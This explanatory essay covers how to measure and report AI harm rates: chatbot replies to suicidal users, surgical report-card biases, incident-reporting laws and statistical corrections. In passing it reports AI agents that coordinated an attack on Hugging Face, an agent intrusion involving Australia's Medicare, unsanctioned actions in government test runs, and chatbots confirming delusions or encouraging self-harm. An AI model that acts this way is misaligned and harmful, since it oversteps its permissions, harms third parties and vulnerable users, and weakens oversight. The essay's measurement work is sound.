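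These three scores for one model on one subject range from 86% to 98.6%. The 86% and OpenAI's 91% come from different sets of questions, so comparing them doesn't show that ChatGPT is safer. Anthropic ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on its public website, so the scores don't exactly reflect what users get. The company also gave no estimate of how many users express suicidal thoughts.

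Another study by Anthropic comes closer to reporting a harm rate. Anthropic searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion, and 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. The study gives the unit, the period and the actual level, all of which are missing from OpenAI's 65%.

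The study measures potential harm, because Anthropic could seldom see what users did afterwards. Claude also graded its own conversations, though the researchers checked its grading against human labels. They reported that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which is an unfavorable result for Anthropic. That trend comes only from conversations users had rated, and the kind of people who give ratings may have changed.

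### What would surgeons do?

Its figures are well worth having because only the developer has the logs and the denominator for the harm rate. An outsider can test the public version of a chatbot, but can't find out how many people told it last week that they wanted to die. But the developer also controls who uses the system, and decides what counts as harm, whether to attribute a harm to the system and whether to disclose it. Like anyone who publishes figures about their own work, the developer has reasons to make the figures look better as well as to improve the system.

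American heart surgeons were in this position in the 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effects of report cards for coronary bypass surgery. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse for it.

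The surgeons had much less control over their reported rates than OpenAI has over its own. The states defined the outcome and published the results, and deaths are hard to misclassify. But the surgeons chose whom to operate on, and they knew things about their patients that the states' records left out. If the records show only that a patient has diabetes, a surgeon can improve his adjusted death rate by turning away patients whose diabetes is unusually severe. Dranove and colleagues add that a few deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few unexpected survivals would do little for it.

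Suppose surgeons used to operate on everyone but now refuse half of the sickest patients, who are twice as likely to die without the operation as with it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients, operated on | 16 of 800 die | 16 of 800 die |
| Sick patients, operated on | 20 of 200 die | 10 of 100 die |
| Sick patients, refused | None | 20 of 100 die |
| Death rate among patients operated on | 3.6% | 2.9% |
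| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 36 | 46 |

The death rate after surgery falls by a fifth while ten more people die.

In one survey that Dranove's team cite, 63% of surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, describes another survey, in which two thirds of the New York surgeons said they would be less likely to do a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which the state published no death rates.

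Dranove and colleagues studied all elderly Americans on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who went to hospital with a heart attack from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on could not change who was in this group. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. After the report cards appeared, bypass operations shifted toward healthier patients, costs rose and sicker patients did worse. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, one of the benefits supporters had hoped for.

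Other researchers think the report cards did more good than that. A study of Medicare patients, summarised in California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, found that New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state in 1992 and had improved significantly faster than the country as a whole. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) notes that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects on patients, although the studies vary widely. Care could plausibly have improved because surgeons with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practising, as Jha and Epstein found in a 2006 study reported by MDedge. They also found that hospitals with good grades didn't gain market share.

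Studies that follow only the patients who had surgery can't refute Dranove's objection, because refusing sick patients would produce the same improvement. But *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, calls Dranove's evidence of a rise in average mortality in the two states statistically marginal. There is good evidence that surgeons avoided some sick patients, but it is less certain that more patients died as a result.

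Hospitals could also change the adjusted rate through their paperwork. A surgeon's adjusted rate is

adjusted rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

Suppose a surgeon has six deaths among 200 patients, the state's formula predicts six, and the state average is 3%. His adjusted rate is 3%. If his hospital starts recording lung disease in more of these patients, the formula may predict eight deaths, and his rate falls to 2.25% although the patients and deaths are the same. Green and Wintfeld, who assessed the New York programme in 1995, found that hospitals recorded many more risk factors after it began. Some of the increase may have come from honestly correcting careless records, which would make the later rates more accurate. But comparing the two periods would still exaggerate the improvement.

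A chatbot developer could produce either effect without intending to. If ChatGPT ended a conversation whenever someone mentioned suicide, it would give fewer undesired replies, and the people it turned away would be missing from the figures, as the refused patients were. If OpenAI widened its definition of suicidal intent to include milder cases, the share of bad replies would probably fall, because milder cases are easier to answer. The remedy that worked for surgery was to follow everyone at risk, which for a chatbot means everyone whose messages were flagged under a fixed rule, including people it refused to talk to.

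### Harms that the developer finds out about late

A company can have logs of a harm and still not notice it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July. If OpenAI had calculated its harm rate during those four days, it would have left out an attack that was already public.

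The second case took longer to come to light. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a June intrusion involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told Australia in September. Any figure for June published in July would have been too low, even if the company had reported everything it knew.

Delays like these make the most recent period look the safest. Suppose a developer's agents cause ten intrusions every month, and the developer discovers five of them in the same month, three in the next and two in the month after that.

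| Month | Intrusions | Discovered by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| July | 10 | 10 |
| August | 10 | 8 |
| September | 10 | 5 |

The count seems to halve in two months although nothing has changed. A developer can prevent this misunderstanding by publishing when each event happened and when it found out, and by revising its old totals. The gaps between dates are also informative. In the Australian case, the time before August reflects how well OpenAI monitored its agents, and the time from August to September reflects how quickly it told those affected.

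### What developers must report by law

Three laws require some AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. The table is based on Mengesha and colleagues' summary of those laws as they stood in May 2026, with the agencies added from the laws themselves.

| Law | What developers must report | Who receives it | Must anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
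| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | National authorities | No |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, for frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The state's Department of Financial Services | No |

Two of these duties are not yet fully in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before those dates.

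Under the EU's definition, a single death is a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. California's definition is much narrower. A harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, and a loss of control normally counts only if somebody is hurt. The law therefore usually wouldn't cover one user's suicide, and it might not cover an intrusion that injured nobody.

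The developer must also decide whether its system caused the harm. Under Article 73, it must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. In a case like Adam Raine's, a company that sincerely believes its chatbot was not the cause might conclude that it has nothing to report.

The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. Article 73 normally allows 15 days, California also allows 15, and New York will allow 72 hours. A company that took two months to notice an intrusion and then reported it the next day would meet all three deadlines.

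Regulators will learn of incidents that journalists miss, but outsiders won't be able to calculate a rate from these reports. From 2027, California's office must send the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary, but none of the laws requires developers to report how many people or conversations were exposed. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the two EU articles go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them.

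### Outside investigators and evaluators

In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Neither company's disclosure alone could have established nearly as much about how the agents behaved, because each company had a stake in how the attack was reported.

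The 1,200 agents that METR studied were closer to a single trial in which a plan spread than to 1,200 separate trials, because they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Another group of the same size might have produced no attackers or a thousand, so 58% is not a reliable rate per agent. For the same reason, a developer could truthfully report either one incident or 700. METR also investigated an attack that was already known, so we can infer little from its work about how many others went unnoticed.

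Evaluators who run their own tests can look for problems before a victim reports them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be from about 4% to 15%. AISI knew the total number of runs and decided for itself what counted as an unsanctioned action, which makes its figure more trustworthy than a company's own. But it ran these tests under special conditions, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often a customer's agent would do something similar. To use the number, a reader would need to know which safeguards were on, what the model had permission to do, and whether the test environment gave it unusual opportunities to misbehave.

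Live use is harder for outsiders to study. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude.

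The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received the percentage in each category without seeing any conversations. Anthropic admits that badly worded questions produced misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying text. Anthropic also paid for the runs, left out business customers and checked every category before giving it to the researchers. Imperial College London audited the released data for privacy but did not check whether Claude had sorted the conversations correctly.

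The three groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. None of the groups set out to measure a harm rate. The same arrangement could be used to study self-harm if a few clinicians could read a sample of conversations under strict confidentiality, which would settle the question of classification errors.

Such an audit also needs to include users whom the software did not flag, because a sample of flagged conversations would reveal false alarms but not missed cases. If the software missed 1 in every 1,000 unflagged users, clinicians would have to read the conversations of 10,000 of them to find about ten missed cases. Clinicians could work faster by reading mostly conversations that the software scored just below its threshold, plus a smaller random sample of the rest. They would then need to weight the results to correct for the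 uneven sampling.

OpenAI already employs people who do part of this work. Its Trusted Contact feature alerts a person the user has chosen if the user may be in serious danger, and OpenAI says a trained reviewer checks every alert before it goes out. The share of alerts that reviewers reject would give outsiders a rough idea of how often the software raises false alarms, and OpenAI could publish it without revealing anything about any user.

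In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators could see incidents before the company decided whether to disclose them. The usefulness of their findings will depend on whether they can choose which records to examine and can publish without the company's permission.

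### Massey's register

Isaac Massey had proposed a stricter arrangement in 1722, before he wrote his letter to Jurin. As Spadafora recounts, he wanted a register listing the name and address of everyone who was inoculated, the date, and the result, "good or bad". If any of them later caught smallpox, someone was to inform the Royal College of Physicians, which would add a note to the entry.

Jurin also asked for registers, but he relied on inoculators to send him their results voluntarily, and he was a known supporter of inoculation. Massey's register would have been compulsory and would have kept the College informed of later failures. Massey opposed inoculation and, as Spadafora remarks, surely expected the results to prove him right, but a supporter could have accepted the same register. If it had existed, nobody could have quietly left out a death from the spring of 1722 or forgotten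 the successes, as Edlin complained had happened.

An AI company could not choose its cases after seeing how they turned out if an outside body had a record of them from the start. For agent tests, the company could give that body a numbered entry for every test before it starts and fill in the result afterwards, so that any missing result would be visible. For a chatbot, the outside body could draw a random sample of accounts at the start of the year, keep the users' identities confidential, and check at the end of the year what had happened to them, using hospital and death records for those who had consented. The company would still supply most of the data.

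## Estimate a corrected rate or a range

Nobody keeps a register like Massey's for AI systems, so anyone who wants a harm rate now has to estimate it from incomplete records. An analyst can correct for errors of known size and give a range to cover errors of unknown size. When the evidence can't support any figure, the analyst should say so.

### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure that begins with a question in a fixed form: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen per period? They adapted this form from a template that doctors use to frame questions about treatments. Because the question comes first, the analyst must choose the unit of exposure and the case definition before looking at any counts.

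The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and grades the evidence for each.

| Tier | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source that counts the thing directly, such as crash filings |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined |
| 3 | Experts' judgement of a plausible range |
| 4 | No estimate, because experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

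The result gets the weaker of the two grades. Its label depends on whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish either direction, the trend is "unclassifiable", the label Mengesha and colleagues used for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In Verizon's data, confirmed breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About 70% of the sector's records didn't give the firm's size, and nobody counts the attacks that fail.

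### The self-harm estimate

In their main case, they ask how many conversations there are each year in which an American seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them.

No company publishes the number of Americans who use AI chatbots each week, so they estimated it from partial sources. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, kept the 18% who are American, and used OpenAI's share of web traffic to scale the figure up to include other companies' chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's 0.15% as the share of users who have a relevant conversation each week.

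They estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's own tests. They put that share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, and 8% after an update in October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
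| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The paper inverts the last division, writing it as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but this does not affect its conclusion. The label is "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

The researchers also estimated how sure they could be of the label. They judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation drew values from those ranges many times and classified each draw. By the paper's formulas, about 82% of draws are mitigating, just under 14% are escalating, and the rest are too flat to classify as either.

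The model then deducts for disagreement about the direction. It classifies only the difference between those two shares, a little under 69%, and divides it between mitigating and escalating in their original proportions. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

### What the fall depends on

The harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of bad replies, so dividing it by the number of conversations gives that share again. If 0.3% of users had such conversations instead of 0.15%, the conversations and harms in both years would double, and the rates would still be 0.60 and 0.33. The user numbers matter only because rapid growth in 2025 gives the later months more weight. The fall in the rate therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's grades.

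The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, so it ignores this link. Correcting that would make the result look more certain. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the uncertainty about conversations, "mitigating" rises to about 80%. But the factors are rough judgements, and if each year's share of bad replies could be wrong by a factor of 3, "mitigating" falls to about 42% and "unclassifiable" rises to 46%.

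About five sixths of the fall comes from the step from 60% to 20% in August 2025, and OpenAI's evidence for that step is weak. Its 65% improvement in live traffic leaves out GPT-4o. Clinicians did compare GPT-4o with the October version, but they found only 52% fewer undesired replies in the newer model, and a drop from 60% to 8% would mean 87% fewer. If the October version failed 8% of the time and the clinicians' 52% is right, GPT-4o failed about 17% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the clinicians and the software graded different samples.

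An outside test pointed in the opposite direction, according to *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025). Researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts, and GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies to GPT-4o's 52. Futurism identifies the researchers as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. If the replies were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Some prompts asked for dangerous material instead of support, so they don't match the question Mengesha and colleagues asked.

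Extending OpenAI's grades to other companies' chatbots is also doubtful. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a comparison by the research organisation RAND in which Gemini avoided even harmless factual questions about suicide, while ChatGPT and Claude answered some dangerous ones. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that 35.7% of Character.ai's replies to simulated users were harmful. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports serious harm rates of 8–12% for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. These tests used different questions and mostly later models, so their figures can't replace OpenAI's, but they give reason to expect products to differ.

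The next table keeps the growth in use and changes only the share of bad replies.

| Assumption | 2024 | 2025 | Change, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grades apply to every chatbot | 60% | 33% | Down 45% |
| Other companies' chatbots, 35% of use, stayed at 60% | 60% | 43% | Down 29% |
| GPT-4o failed 17% of the time, to fit the clinicians' ratings | 17% | 14% | Down 15% |
| The campaign group's results, then a 65% improvement in October | 43% | 36% | Down 17% |
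| The campaign group's results, with no improvement in October | 43% | 48% | Up 12% |

The last row is hard to believe because it leaves out OpenAI's live measurements of the October update. The rate of harmful replies probably fell, but the drop could easily have been a third of the published size. Even these figures are calculated as if everyone used the default model, but ChatGPT still offered GPT-4o in early 2026.

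### Do the biases cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend can be reliable even when the figures behind it are not, because a bias that stays the same affects both periods equally. The arithmetic is correct:

reported change = true change × (bias in the later period ÷ bias in the earlier period)

If OpenAI's difficult test conversations exaggerate failures tenfold in both years, the true rates are 0.06 and 0.033, still a 45% fall. But the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations would be ten times too high, so they deserve much less trust than the trend.

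This works only if the biases were stable, and several probably weren't. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that any error in applying OpenAI's grades to other chatbots grew as OpenAI's share of use shrank. OpenAI also measured the 0.15% figure only once, in October 2025. If the figure was half that in 2024, relevant conversations rose sixfold rather than threefold.

Direct counts can have the same problem. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues used the number of crash reports sent to the US road safety regulator, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. Their model assigns a 91% probability to "mitigating", partly because they used an error factor of only 1.1 for the crash counts.

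But in 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor scrapes. If 42% of the crashes that the old rule would have covered went unreported in 2025, the true rate didn't fall. That is possible because IIHS judged only 22% of the earlier reports serious enough to report to the police. An analyst could avoid the problem by applying the 2025 rule to both years' reports.

Standard corrections for under-reporting don't solve this because they assume a constant probability of reporting, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) notes in its analysis of the FDA's device reports. The overall share of harms recorded can also stay level while reporting rates and the mix of incidents change. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) finds a fairly steady overall share of unrecorded deaths, but warns that this may hide better reporting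 of large incidents while the average incident got smaller.

Similar shifts can affect AI companies' own data. Trout and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew about 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about an eighth. The true rate of violations per message fell by more than that if OpenAI also got better at finding violations, but it may not have fallen at all if OpenAI narrowed its rules.

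### Bounds on what nobody recorded

When some outcomes are missing, an analyst can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds. Suppose a company flags 1,000 users as being at risk and follows up 800 of them, of whom 40 have come to harm.

| Assumption about the 200 missing users | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| None came to harm | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |
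| They fared like the others | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| All came to harm | 240 of 1,000, or 24% |

The company would probably publish the 5%. That figure is right only if losing touch with a user is unrelated to harm, but a user who has died can't answer a survey. The gap between the bounds always equals the missing share, here 20 percentage points, so without further assumptions the company can narrow it only by finding more of the missing people.

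Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest using such bounds for incident databases, where the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, and it captures between 5% and 20% of incidents each year. The true number was then between 500 and 2,000 in the first year and between 1,000 and 4,000 in the second, so the change could be anything from a halving to an eightfold rise. An analyst who reports that incidents doubled is assuming that the capture rate was the same in both years.

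### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Selection needs another kind of check. Suppose users of a companion chatbot harm themselves at twice the rate of non-users, a relative risk (RR) of 2. Loneliness might explain this if lonely people are both more likely to use the chatbot and more likely to harm themselves. The E-value measures how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the whole association:

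E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For an RR of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To account for the doubling by itself, loneliness would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among users and make self-harm at least 3.4 times as likely. When both of these ratios equal x, the largest bias a trait can cause is x² ÷ (2x − 1). Setting that equal to RR and solving for x gives the formula for the E-value.

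The two ratios don't have to be equal. A trait that made self-harm ten times as likely would need to be only 2.25 times as common among users to produce an RR of 2.

| RR | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5.4 |

A high E-value can be falsely reassuring. In the Coronary Drug Project, men who neglected their placebo died at 1.87 times the rate of men who took it, which gives an E-value of 3.1. Other differences between the men almost certainly explained most or all of that gap. Several differences can together produce a gap this large even if, as an analyst might have suspected, no single one is strong enough.

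The E-value also accounts only for differences between the groups, not for missing records or wrong attributions. If relatives of chatbot users are twice as likely to report a case of self-harm as other families are, the RR will be 2 even if the two groups are identical.

### Estimating the missing harms from two databases

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases were missed from the overlap between two lists. Biologists invented it to count animals, and researchers have since used versions of it for deaths in wars and at sea. With two lists, the estimate is

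total = (cases in A × cases in B) ÷ cases in both

Suppose database A has 100 incidents, database B has 60, and 30 appear in both. B contains 30% of A's incidents. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. The databases together list 130 distinct incidents, so 70 are in neither.

This requires that being in A doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be in B. The assumption fails when both databases draw on the same news. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and newspapers covered 200 of them. If A includes a random half of those 200 and B a random 30%, the expected counts are 100 in A, 60 in B and 30 in both, as above. The formula then gives 200, which is the number of incidents in the news, and misses the other 800. Two independent databases of these sizes would share about six incidents.

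For this reason, an estimate from the overlap between the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would usually be too low. Missed matches push the estimate up instead. If an analyst recognised only 20 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. Such mistakes are likely because the OECD monitor often splits one event into several entries.

Pairs of lists work better when they come from different kinds of observer. A regulator's reports and a hospital's records would have less built-in overlap than two collections of news stories. With three or more lists, statisticians can also model the dependence between lists. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) describes this as a popular way to estimate the uncounted harms of war.

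The migrant study estimated that records captured 62% to 81% of deaths in the central Mediterranean, leaving 6,210 to 15,701 unrecorded. But adding more lists cannot reveal harms that every observer is bound to miss.

### How small errors became a 29-fold understatement

Each method above deals with one kind of error, but a published rate can contain several. The following example is invented.

A chatbot has 10 million users. In a year it harms 1 in every 100,000 of the 90% who are at low risk, and 20 in every 100,000 of the 10% who are at high risk. The true rate per 100,000 users is

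(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 20) = 2.9

There are 290 harms in total, 200 of them in the high-risk group. The company reports a rate only for users who pass a mental health screening, which excludes the high-risk group even though those people still use the chatbot.

| Step | Harms counted | Users counted | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harms among all users | 290 | 10 million | 2.9 |
| Leave out the high-risk group | 90 | 9 million | 1 |
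| Attribute half of the harms to the chatbot | 45 | 9 million | 0.5 |
| Record a fifth of those | 9 | 9 million | 0.1 |

The three errors multiply (2.9 × 2 × 5 = 29), so the published rate is 29 times too low. This could happen without anyone lying, because the company could describe its screening honestly, its reviewers could be cautious about blaming the software, and most families might never think of reporting a harm.

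The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | True rate | Published rate | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 0.1 | 29 times |
| Include the high-risk group | 2.9 | 0.29 | 10 times |
| Leave out only half of the high-risk group | 2.9 | 0.2 | 14.5 times |
| Attribute every harm | 2.9 | 0.2 | 14.5 times |
| Record every attributed harm | 2.9 | 0.5 | 5.8 times |
| Record only a tenth | 2.9 | 0.05 | 58 times |
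| High-risk users are 5% of the total, not 10% | 1.95 | 0.1 | 19.5 times |
| High-risk users face 50 harms per 100,000, not 20 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 59 times |

Better recording helps most here because poor recording was the largest single error. The last row is more worrying, because the published rate stays the same even though the chatbot becomes two and a half times as dangerous to the people it already hurts most. No improvement in attribution or recording would reveal that change while the company leaves those users out.

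As with the diet planner, wrong attributions can partly hide such errors. If reviewers also blamed the chatbot for 0.5 background harms per 100,000, the published rate would rise to 0.2.

### Print every defensible rate

Jurin let readers exclude deaths and see how the rate changed. The company could do the same by publishing a table like this one, with rates per 100,000 users.

| Harms counted | Screened users | All users |
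|---|---|---|
| Recorded and attributed by reviewers | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| All recorded harms that the chatbot caused | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Attributed harms, corrected for missing records | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| All harms caused, corrected for missing records | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The top-left figure is the only one the company can take directly from its files. It is based on only nine recorded harms, so chance alone makes any value from about 0.05 to 0.19 plausible. Calculating the second row requires a comparison group, and calculating the bottom two rows requires an estimate of how many harms go unrecorded. If the capture rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the 2.9 should be reported as a range from 1.45 to 5.8.

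The right-hand column needs data on the high-risk users. A company without such data could still give bounds. If those users' rate is between 1 and 50 per 100,000, the overall rate is between 1 and 5.9. That range is wide, but readers learn more from it than from a precise 0.1.

Someone deciding whether to allow the chatbot at all needs the figure in the bottom-right cell of the table. A parent whose child has been suicidal needs the rate for high-risk users, 20 per 100,000, which isn't in the table. A company that knows this rate should report it separately.

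### A checklist for reading a published rate

- Restate the rate as a four-part question: among whom, with what opportunity for harm, how many of which events, over what period? If a part is missing, look for it before using the number.
- Check whether anyone left out of the rate still uses the system.
- Recalculate the rate with the disputed harms counted, and again without them.
- Ask what share of the harms could have reached the source, and whether a new rule, detection tool or burst of publicity changed that share.
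- Check whether the harms and the exposure come from the same estimate. If they do, cancel it and see what evidence remains.
- Look for a test by someone with no stake in the answer.
- Work out how many missing harms would reverse the conclusion, and whether that many could plausibly be missing.
- If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, treat the rate as unknown.
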